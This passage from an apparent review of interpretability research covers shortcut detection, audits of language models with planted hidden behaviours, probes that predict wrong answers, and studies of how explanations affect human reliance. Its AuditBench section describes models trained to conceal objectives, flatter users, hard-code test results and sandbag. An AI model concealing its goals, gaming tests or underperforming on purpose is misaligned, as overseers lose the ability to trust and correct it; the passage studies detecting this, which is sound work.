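Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. Among those who didn't know, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the clean model's at 4. That is a small success, so "ineffective" seems slightly too strong, but a median of 3 means that people were still undecided about a plainly faulty model.

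Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence that people can't see. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut, a clue that went with one class, and 100 without. They used 70 of each to teach another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from. On the remaining networks, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With heat maps, it did well even on pictures that lacked the clue, provided they belonged to that class.

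So the maps contain information about shortcuts that aren't in the picture. But the classifier learned to detect a shortcut from 70 networks that had that same shortcut, and a hospital that could supply those networks would already know about it.

### Newer ways to search

Several newer methods try to present unsuspected shortcuts in a form that people can recognise. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) explain an audio classifier's answers by marking the moments in each recording that mattered. They then list the sounds that recur across many explanations for a person to check. They tested the method on data in which they controlled whether misleading sounds went with the right answer. They report that it reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to recognise applause. This is more encouraging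 than Adebayo and colleagues' results, though a subtle difference in recording quality might be harder to name than laughter.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for concepts that an image network relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. It found examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The search needs unbiased data, which a hospital may not have if all its images come from the same scanners. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) starts instead from sensitive attributes that the investigator already knows about.

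Finding a bias may also be easier than understanding a mistake. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that heat maps helped people detect a model's bias, but no heat-map method in the study helped them understand its failures. One proposed reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's decision, but not what the network detected there. If the maps for pneumonia and heart failure highlight the same patch of lung, a doctor can't tell from them how the network distinguishes the two.

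### Language models that hide a behaviour

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can deny that it has a fault. In 2025 Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to compare methods, and a team that knows the objective can't repeat the exercise.

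Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They instilled the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

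The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in some runs it has another tool as well. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
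| Have it write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Supply the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Push its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They worked because a second language model supplied many varied inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator could have the model continue plain text in some runs, but it never did so in two thirds of them.

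Tools that read or change activations helped only on some models. On models trained with documents and given the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations they made little difference, and after the stronger concealment training they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Pushing the activations towards honesty worked particularly badly, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued these false reports.

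Internal evidence helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But with two of the tools that don't look inside the model, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

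In another case, the investigator failed to use relevant evidence from the autoencoder. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never looked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a good hypothesis is easier than thinking of one.

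Looking inside a model could still be useful despite these results. Three of the internal tools, including the autoencoder, examined activations from only 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. That may be why no internal tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the same evidence.

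Other experiments support the use of internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and co-authors in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed. In another 2025 study, Minder and co-authors had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. This method requires the earlier version of the model, which the developer has but most outsiders don't.

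Developers have started to use internal evidence to check their own models. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's 2025 analysis of Claude's activations during a safety audit among the few interpretability results with a precise and well-tested use. In that audit, though, Anthropic was judging a model it had built. Outsiders usually can't repeat such work because most of these methods need the model's weights, which developers often keep private for their most powerful models. Outsiders who can only question a model can still use the tools that did best in AuditBench, if the developer allows that access.

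### Why a clean search proves little

One good experiment can show that a model has a fault, as pasting the tag onto the Ferrari did. But to show that a model has no serious fault, investigators would have to consider every rule it might follow on every input it might receive. Explanations reveal only some of those rules, and investigators may not recognise a fault when they see one.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability can't reliably rule out deception. One reply is that imperfect methods still add evidence.

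Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. She runs an audit that would find such a behaviour 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never accuses an innocent model. The audit finds nothing. The chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is now

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5%. The audit has more than halved the risk, so it was worth doing, but a 4.5% chance of a dangerous hidden behaviour is still large. To get from 10% down to 0.1%, she would need an audit that finds about 99.1% of hidden behaviours.

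The assumption that the audit never reports a fault in a model that has none is optimistic. AuditBench can't test it, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator isn't penalised for wrong guesses. Frequent false alarms would make the audit less useful, because developers would have to investigate them and might start to ignore them.

Repeating an audit doesn't necessarily help, because an investigator with a blind spot can miss the same fault every time. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, three attempts would all fail only about 7% of the time, but the chance of success depends heavily on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with a model that withheld information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 with a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong.

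A method that is worse on average may still be better at finding some faults. With records of automated test conversations, the investigator found the deferential behaviour in 41 of 64 runs but the concern for animals in only 37. Two separate investigations, one using the records and one questioning the model, would therefore find more than either one alone. Giving both tools to the same investigator worked less well, because it relied on the records and asked the model only about a third as many questions. A method that examines the model's internals could likewise be useful in an audit if it finds a few faults that questioning misses.

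Developers can estimate how many faults an audit misses by planting some and counting how many it finds, but a precise estimate takes many planted faults. If an audit found 14 out of 14, we could claim with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 81% of faults of that kind (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). To claim at least 99.1%, we would need it to find about 330 out of 330. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

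A clean result is even weaker evidence when a model has been trained to conceal its behaviour. On the AuditBench models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the developer's audit had a 22.2% chance of finding the behaviour, a clean result would lower her estimate of the chance that it is present from 10% to only about 8%.

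## Can a network's internals predict when it will be wrong?

An audit looks for faults in a whole model, but a doctor reading one diagnosis mainly needs to know whether it is likely to be wrong. Correctness prediction estimates this by giving each answer a score, and a good predictor scores right answers higher than wrong ones. A hospital can then send the low-scoring cases to a doctor, as in selective prediction. The model's confidence can serve as the score, but it is often misleading on unfamiliar cases, so researchers have looked for better signals in the model's activations.

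### Scoring answers

AUC measures how well a predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones. A predictor can get a fairly high AUC without any information about the answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones, and a predictor scores every easy question 1 and every hard question 0. The 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones form 8,400 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 4,500 of them, and 3,400 are ties, which count half. The AUC is therefore 6,200 / 8,400, or about 0.74, but the predictor can't distinguish right answers to hard questions from wrong ones.

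*HARISSA* (2026), which describes self-checks for language models that run on a user's own device, reports a similar figure. A classifier that read only the questions reached an AUC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. It reached only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, because success on MedQA depends more on whether the model has learned a particular fact. Probes on the model's activations did better than this classifier on every task, and better still when they used activations from after the model had written its answer.

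*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations add anything to three easily obtained signals: answer length, the model's confidence and question difficulty. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little when the test mixed answers to different questions, but they still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which question difficulty can't do.

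### Probes for wrong answers and unfamiliar names

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, tested two ways for a model to assess itself. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is true. For P(IK), short for "I know", researchers train the model to predict whether it can answer a question before it proposes an answer. P(True) gave encouraging results on a wide range of tasks. P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks but was poorly calibrated on them.

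Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) found that a probe's success depends heavily on where in the text it reads the activations. Earlier probes typically read them at the end of the response or the end of the question. But if a model writes a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, only the word "Hartford" makes the answer right or wrong. The researchers used a language model to find such words and trained linear probes on the activations there. The table gives AUCs for Mistral 7B Instruct, one of their four models.

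| Score | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence over the response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Lowest confidence within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe's lead was smaller on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where it scored 0.83 on trivia and 0.95 on maths, compared with 0.79 and 0.89 for the lowest confidence within the exact answer. The activations also sometimes indicated the right answer when the model kept writing a wrong one.

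In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an earlier warning sign: whether the model recognises the name in a question. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they then found features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One feature for unknown names worked across all four types of name, and was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

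These features also affected whether the model answered. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction made it decline much less often. When the researchers strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Recognising a name doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a model that has learned two facts about a player may still get a third one wrong.

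### Transfer to new tasks

A hospital would need an error detector to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. There is fairly good evidence that detectors can do this when the new questions require a similar skill. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using activations from before the model began to answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted whether the model would answer other kinds of factual question correctly, and did so better than the model's stated confidence.

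Transfer between different skills is much weaker. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that a probe trained on one skill, such as recalling facts, did no better than the model's confidence when tested on another, such as judging whether a review is positive. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tried training probes on a mixture of tasks to fix this, but the probes still did substantially worse on each task left out of the mixture.

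Each probe scores answers along one direction. If the probe for one task uses the direction (1, 0), and right answers to another task differ from wrong ones only along (0, 1), the probe gives the right and wrong answers to that second task the same score. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares the directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were within 0.17 of zero, so the directions had little in common.

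Many published detectors do badly even when the skill being tested stays the same. *PARALLAX* (2026) re-tested methods that use a model's internal states to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). Only two independent methods consistently beat chance on both of its main datasets, and five others stayed close to chance.

Shortcuts make errors harder to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of a misleading pattern in a model's training data. As the pattern became stronger, detectors based on confidence and on internal states both got worse, because the model made its mistakes confidently and consistently. The marker classifier is an extreme case. It processes a healthy patient's marked image the same way as an ill patient's, so its activations may give no sign that one of the answers is wrong.

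### Checking for a known mechanism

An ordinary probe uses whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training examples, which may not be what makes the answers right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that start instead from a mechanism the model is known to use when it succeeds, then check whether the model uses the same mechanism on a new question. The main method is called counterfactual simulation.

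One of their tasks is to say whether an item's price lies between two others, for example whether a $6 item costs between $5 and $8. Earlier research had found that a language model solves this with two internal comparisons, one with the lower bound and one with the upper. The answer should be "yes" only if the item passes both. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers collect questions that the model answers correctly. These are the verified examples.
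2. They search for the activations that hold each comparison. To do this, they train a set of directions so that copying the activations' components along them from one verified example into another changes the answer as the rule predicts.
3. For a new question, they copy the same components into several verified examples and count how often the output matches the rule's prediction.

If a single direction v of length 1 holds the comparison, copying replaces the verified example's activations a with

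a′ = a − (a·v)v + (b·v)v

where b is the list of activations from the new question. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), a is (3, 1) and b is (1, 3). Then a·v is 2.6, b·v is 3 and a′ is (3.24, 1.32). Along v, a′ now matches the new question, and in every other direction it still matches the verified example.

Suppose the model says "yes" to the $6 question. If it followed the rule, the item passed the comparison with the lower bound. Copying that result into three verified examples should have these effects:

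| Verified example | Lower bound | Upper bound | Original answer | Predicted answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a $3 item between $4 and $9? | Fails | Passes | No | Yes |
| Is a $7 item between $2 and $9? | Passes | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a $9 item between $3 and $6? | Passes | Fails | No | No |

Only the first answer should change. If the outputs match the predictions for 9 out of 10 verified examples, the score is 0.9. If an unfamiliar currency sign has disrupted the comparison, the copied activations should produce more mismatches and a lower score. The researchers check the comparison with the upper bound in the same way.

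One can infer the expected result of a comparison from the question or from the model's answer. Anyone who works it out from the prices in the question has already solved the problem and could check the answer without looking inside the model. Only inferring it from the model's answer would help a user who doesn't know the right answer.

Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which takes less compute. They trained a classifier to read the result of the comparison from the activations and used the classifier's confidence as the score. Value probing was usually less accurate than counterfactual simulation.

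### Five tasks and ten shifts

The main tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks. For each task, the researchers made two changes that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the correct way to solve the task.

| Task | One change | Another change |
|---|---|---|
| Check a price | New currency sign (96% to 91%) | Typing errors (96% to 80%) |
| Find the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names (98% to 83%) | New wording (98% to 71%) |
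| Name a city's country | Japanese text (90% to 86%) | Misleading examples (90% to 78%) |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on (65% to 60%) | Extra option saying "The correct answer is A" (65% to 55%) |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Longer passages (97% to 96%) | New wording (97% to 92%) |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten changed settings, with an average AUC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On the original price questions, an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt did better, with an AUC of 0.955 compared with 0.907. When the currency sign changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Someone choosing an error detector by its performance on the original questions would therefore have picked the probe, which did much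 worse after the change.

However, the model's confidence did as well or better in some cases. With longer Harry Potter passages, confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. On the original exam questions, they scored 0.810 and 0.785. Those questions range from algebra to law and share only a multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism explains how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer.

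Confidence also remained a good predictor of errors when the change was mild. In one version of the city task, the prompt first gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city in another country. Some choices of country lowered the model's accuracy more than others.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC of confidence | AUC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
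| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With Vietnamese examples, the extra work of counterfactual simulation gained nothing. With Surinamese ones, it made a large difference.

### Signs of a rule in small networks

Huang and colleagues predict whether one model's answers are right, while Li and colleagues predict which rule a network will follow on unfamiliar data. For their 270 parenthesis networks, the main candidates were the counting and nesting rules.

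To predict the rule, they examined each network's attention heads, components that each produce a separate pattern of attention. They flagged a network if, on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, at least one head gave clearly more or clearly less attention to positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far (only the third in "())(") than to the other positions.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of the flagged ones mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The flag missed 32% of the networks that mostly followed the rule.

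A simpler predictor sometimes did better than the flag. When Li and colleagues tested both on networks held out at random, the flag had an AUC of 0.85, while a predictor that used only training settings, such as the number of layers, reached 0.95. Someone with the training records would have gained little by looking inside those networks. But when every held-out network had a combination of settings that the simpler predictor hadn't seen, its AUC fell to 0.54, about chance, while the flag still reached 0.73.

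Li and colleagues found a similar sign in 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first-auxiliary rule gives a question starting with "Doesn't", while the main-clause rule correctly gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Networks with a head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to follow the main-clause rule on unfamiliar ones. On held-out networks, this sign predicted which rule a network would follow with an AUC of 0.76.

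### Signs that don't cause the behaviour

To test whether these attention patterns caused the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues made the networks attend equally to all earlier positions. In the question-forming networks, removing the predictive pattern barely changed the choice of rule.

The parenthesis networks had two main types of predictive head. One type always attended most to positions where closing parentheses were ahead. Flattening attention made networks with these heads follow the nesting rule less often, as we would expect if the heads helped carry it out. The other type attended most to different positions depending on whether closing parentheses were still ahead at the end of the string. Flattening attention made networks with these heads follow the nesting rule more often, so the attention had been making them less likely to follow the rule it predicted.

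Li and colleagues got that result when they sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the second type changed their pattern on unfamiliar strings. The question-forming networks are therefore the clearer example of a sign that predicts a rule without helping to carry it out.

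Flattening attention in the parenthesis networks lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only familiar strings might have wrongly concluded that attention hardly mattered.

### Does a forecast need a faithful explanation?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal how it will behave. Li and colleagues found evidence against this, because some of their signs predicted the rule without supporting it. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without claiming that hair colour causes it.

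*Grounding Probes* (2026) provides another counterexample. A second language model reads text written by a first, and a probe on the second model's activations estimates whether the source documents support that text. The probe can detect unsupported statements without access to the mechanism that produced them.

Affecting the answer isn't enough to make an activation a good predictor of correctness either. Huang and colleagues found some activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. They attribute this to the model computing these activations easily whether it goes on to succeed or fail. Choosing causally relevant activations also didn't make an ordinary probe robust. The score of a probe on the activations that hold the price comparisons fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency sign changed.

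So an explanation doesn't have to be causally faithful to forecast failure. But an error detector is a classifier and can learn shortcuts. A probe that recognises hard questions will fail where the hard questions look different, and Li and colleagues' sign might fail in networks trained another way. A causal mechanism gives some reason to expect a forecast to hold in new conditions, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a real advantage. Without a causal mechanism, the only reason to expect the forecast to hold is a record of successful predictions in similar conditions.

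Repairing errors depends more on knowing their cause than predicting them does. A developer who wanted to weaken the nesting rule might switch off heads that predict it, but in some networks this would strengthen the rule.

### What both methods need in advance

Neither method can start from a model and a pile of unlabelled cases.

| | Counterfactual simulation | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
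| Rules | The correct way to solve the task, at least in part | The rules a network might follow |
| Examples | Questions that the model answers correctly | Networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar data is already known |
| Access | Activations, with the ability to change them | Attention on familiar inputs |
| Largest model tested | 13 billion parameters | About 19 million parameters |

Counterfactual simulation needs no wrong answers to learn from, which helps when errors are rare. But it requires running the model several times for every answer it checks. Huang and colleagues measured confidence on a model with 70 billion parameters but didn't try counterfactual simulation on it because of the computation required.

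The method also assumes that the mechanism found on familiar data is the right one for the task. Suppose researchers discover that the marker classifier uses the rule "marker means pneumonia" and check for that mechanism at the second hospital. Copying the marker information into verified images would change the diagnosis as the rule predicts for every patient. Right and wrong answers would all get a perfect score, so the AUC would be 0.5. If the researchers had instead proposed that the network detects clouding in the lungs, they would not have found that mechanism even at the first hospital, which would have been a useful warning.

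Most questions that people ask a large language model, such as "What is wrong with this patient?", cannot be answered correctly by a rule as short as two comparisons. Huang and colleagues used prompts that followed fixed templates, and they excluded responses that were undecided or impossible to mark. They suggest that partial knowledge of a mechanism can still help, for instance when a model writes medical records with references to structured data that a program can check. Li and colleagues' approach would require training many copies of a large model and observing how they behave on unfamiliar data. That would be extremely expensive, and a hospital that already had such data could test its own model on that data directly.

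In their paper on making interpretability actionable, Orgad and colleagues propose using both lines of research to decide when to return a model's answer and when to pass the question on. How useful such a system is depends on how common errors are, which AUC doesn't take into account. Huang and colleagues tested their predictors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that a model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a cut-off flags 80% of its errors and 20% of its right answers. The cut-off flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so a doctor who reviews all 230 finds an error in about one in six, and the other ten errors go unflagged. *Grounding Probes* reports a similar difficulty. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 for two models that produced unsupported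 text roughly 10% of the time.

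## Do people rely on models more wisely when shown explanations?

An error detector can flag answers for a doctor to examine, but she still has to decide whether to accept each one. Many developers hope that an explanation will help her decide. Researchers test this by giving people cases, including some that the model gets wrong, and counting how often they accept its answer.

### How the experiments work

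In a typical experiment, one group decides alone, a second group sees the model's answers, and a third sees the same answers with explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, participants read a claim, an AI's verdict with its stated certainty, and an explanation, and they can open the evidence the AI used. They then decide whether to rely on the verdict, rate their confidence in that decision, and tick the sources of information they used to make it.

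Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Average accuracy can rise even while over-reliance gets worse. In this invented example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| What people see | Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| AI's answer and explanation | 74 | 5 | 79 |

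Explanations raised people's accuracy from 76% to 79% but reduced the share of the AI's errors they caught from 60% to 25%. If people behaved the same way at a hospital where the AI was right half the time, their accuracy would be 70% without explanations and about 59% with them.

Both groups also did worse than the AI alone, which scored 80%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helped. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. They could have done better by accepting all of its answers, so the improvement may show only that the help was persuasive.

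### Teams of people and models

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either did alone. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on reviews and 65% on logic questions. On the review tasks, they paid an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

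One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was highlighted words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person, because the researchers found no automatic method that worked. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, some also gave the case for the alternative, and some included the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low.

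On beer reviews, people scored 82% on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer, they scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence didn't significantly improve scores either. Replacing the AI's highlights with a person's didn't significantly help on the reviews, so poor automatic explanations are probably not the only reason that explanations didn't improve scores.

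When the AI was wrong, one-sided explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions. This contradicts Turek's conclusion from DARPA's studies that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. On book reviews, the explanations raised people's accuracy on the AI's errors by 5%, perhaps because people found most of those errors obvious. Giving people the alternative when the AI's confidence was low made them agree with the AI less often in those cases. But to be accurate, they also had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

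### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023 Jabbour and co-authors tested clinicians with a deliberately biased model. 572 clinicians took part, according to AuntMinnie's news report *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. They read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases without AI help provided a baseline. Each clinician also saw six AI predictions, and the study randomized whether these came with explanations, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

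Another summary, Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw the biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4% gain doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because clinicians had neither predictions nor explanations at baseline.

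The explanations did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, much like a heat map with a bright patch over the scanner marker. A clinician may not realise that such a patch means the model is using a bad rule, and even if she does, she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

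### False trust in language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how these explanations affect people who can't easily check the answer. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems were physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

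The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with a reasoning trace, the full text the model wrote before answering
- the answer with another model's summary of the trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by another model to argue that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it

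False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If someone accepts ten answers and four are wrong, her false-trust rate is 40%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
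| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't fully support this. False trust was highest without any explanation, and people judged answers as accurately with traces as with two-sided explanations. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

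The differences are also uncertain because each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements. The gap between two-sided explanations and no explanation is about seven percentage points, which chance alone could easily produce.

There is stronger evidence that convincing reasoning can hide errors. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

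| Explanation | Found helpful: answers accepted | Found helpful: correct judgements | Not helpful: answers accepted | Not helpful: correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 86.7% | 55.8% | 35.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of trace | 77.3% | 57.0% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| One-sided | 69.3% | 59.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided | 59.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

The published rates imply that people rejected only about 16% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with about 78% when they didn't. For summaries, the figures are about 29% and 82%. The gap is much smaller for one-sided explanations (40% and 50%) and slightly reversed for two-sided ones (55% and 50%). With both one-sided and two-sided explanations, people made more correct judgements overall when they found the explanation helpful.

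This doesn't prove that convincing traces caused the mistakes. People rated the explanation after judging the answer, and they may be more inclined to call an explanation helpful if they have just accepted the answer. Most of the answers whose traces or summaries people found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning that could be lost if every trace were made to read smoothly.

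People found one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time and traces 56.5% of the time. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations, with no access to how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answers. The traces did come from R1, though traces aren't always faithful.

### Do more correct explanations help?

If unfaithful explanations mislead people, faithful ones might work better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested part of this idea by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs of irregular lines, each with an added peak or valley. A simulated AI labelled graphs with an added peak "A" and those with an added valley "B". Random bumps of similar size made the added peak or valley hard to spot, so people needed a heat map to know where to look.

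In four groups, the highlighted region overlapped the true feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 graphs, with feedback after each, and then for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of heat map | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
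| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so a method with a slightly higher faithfulness score may not help users more.

Even fully correct heat maps didn't help everyone. Of the people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the last 20 predictions right, but many others did little better than guessing. When asked what pattern the AI used, 11 of those 23 described the wrong one or none. Some may have learned to use the heat map without being able to put the rule into words.

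People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed.

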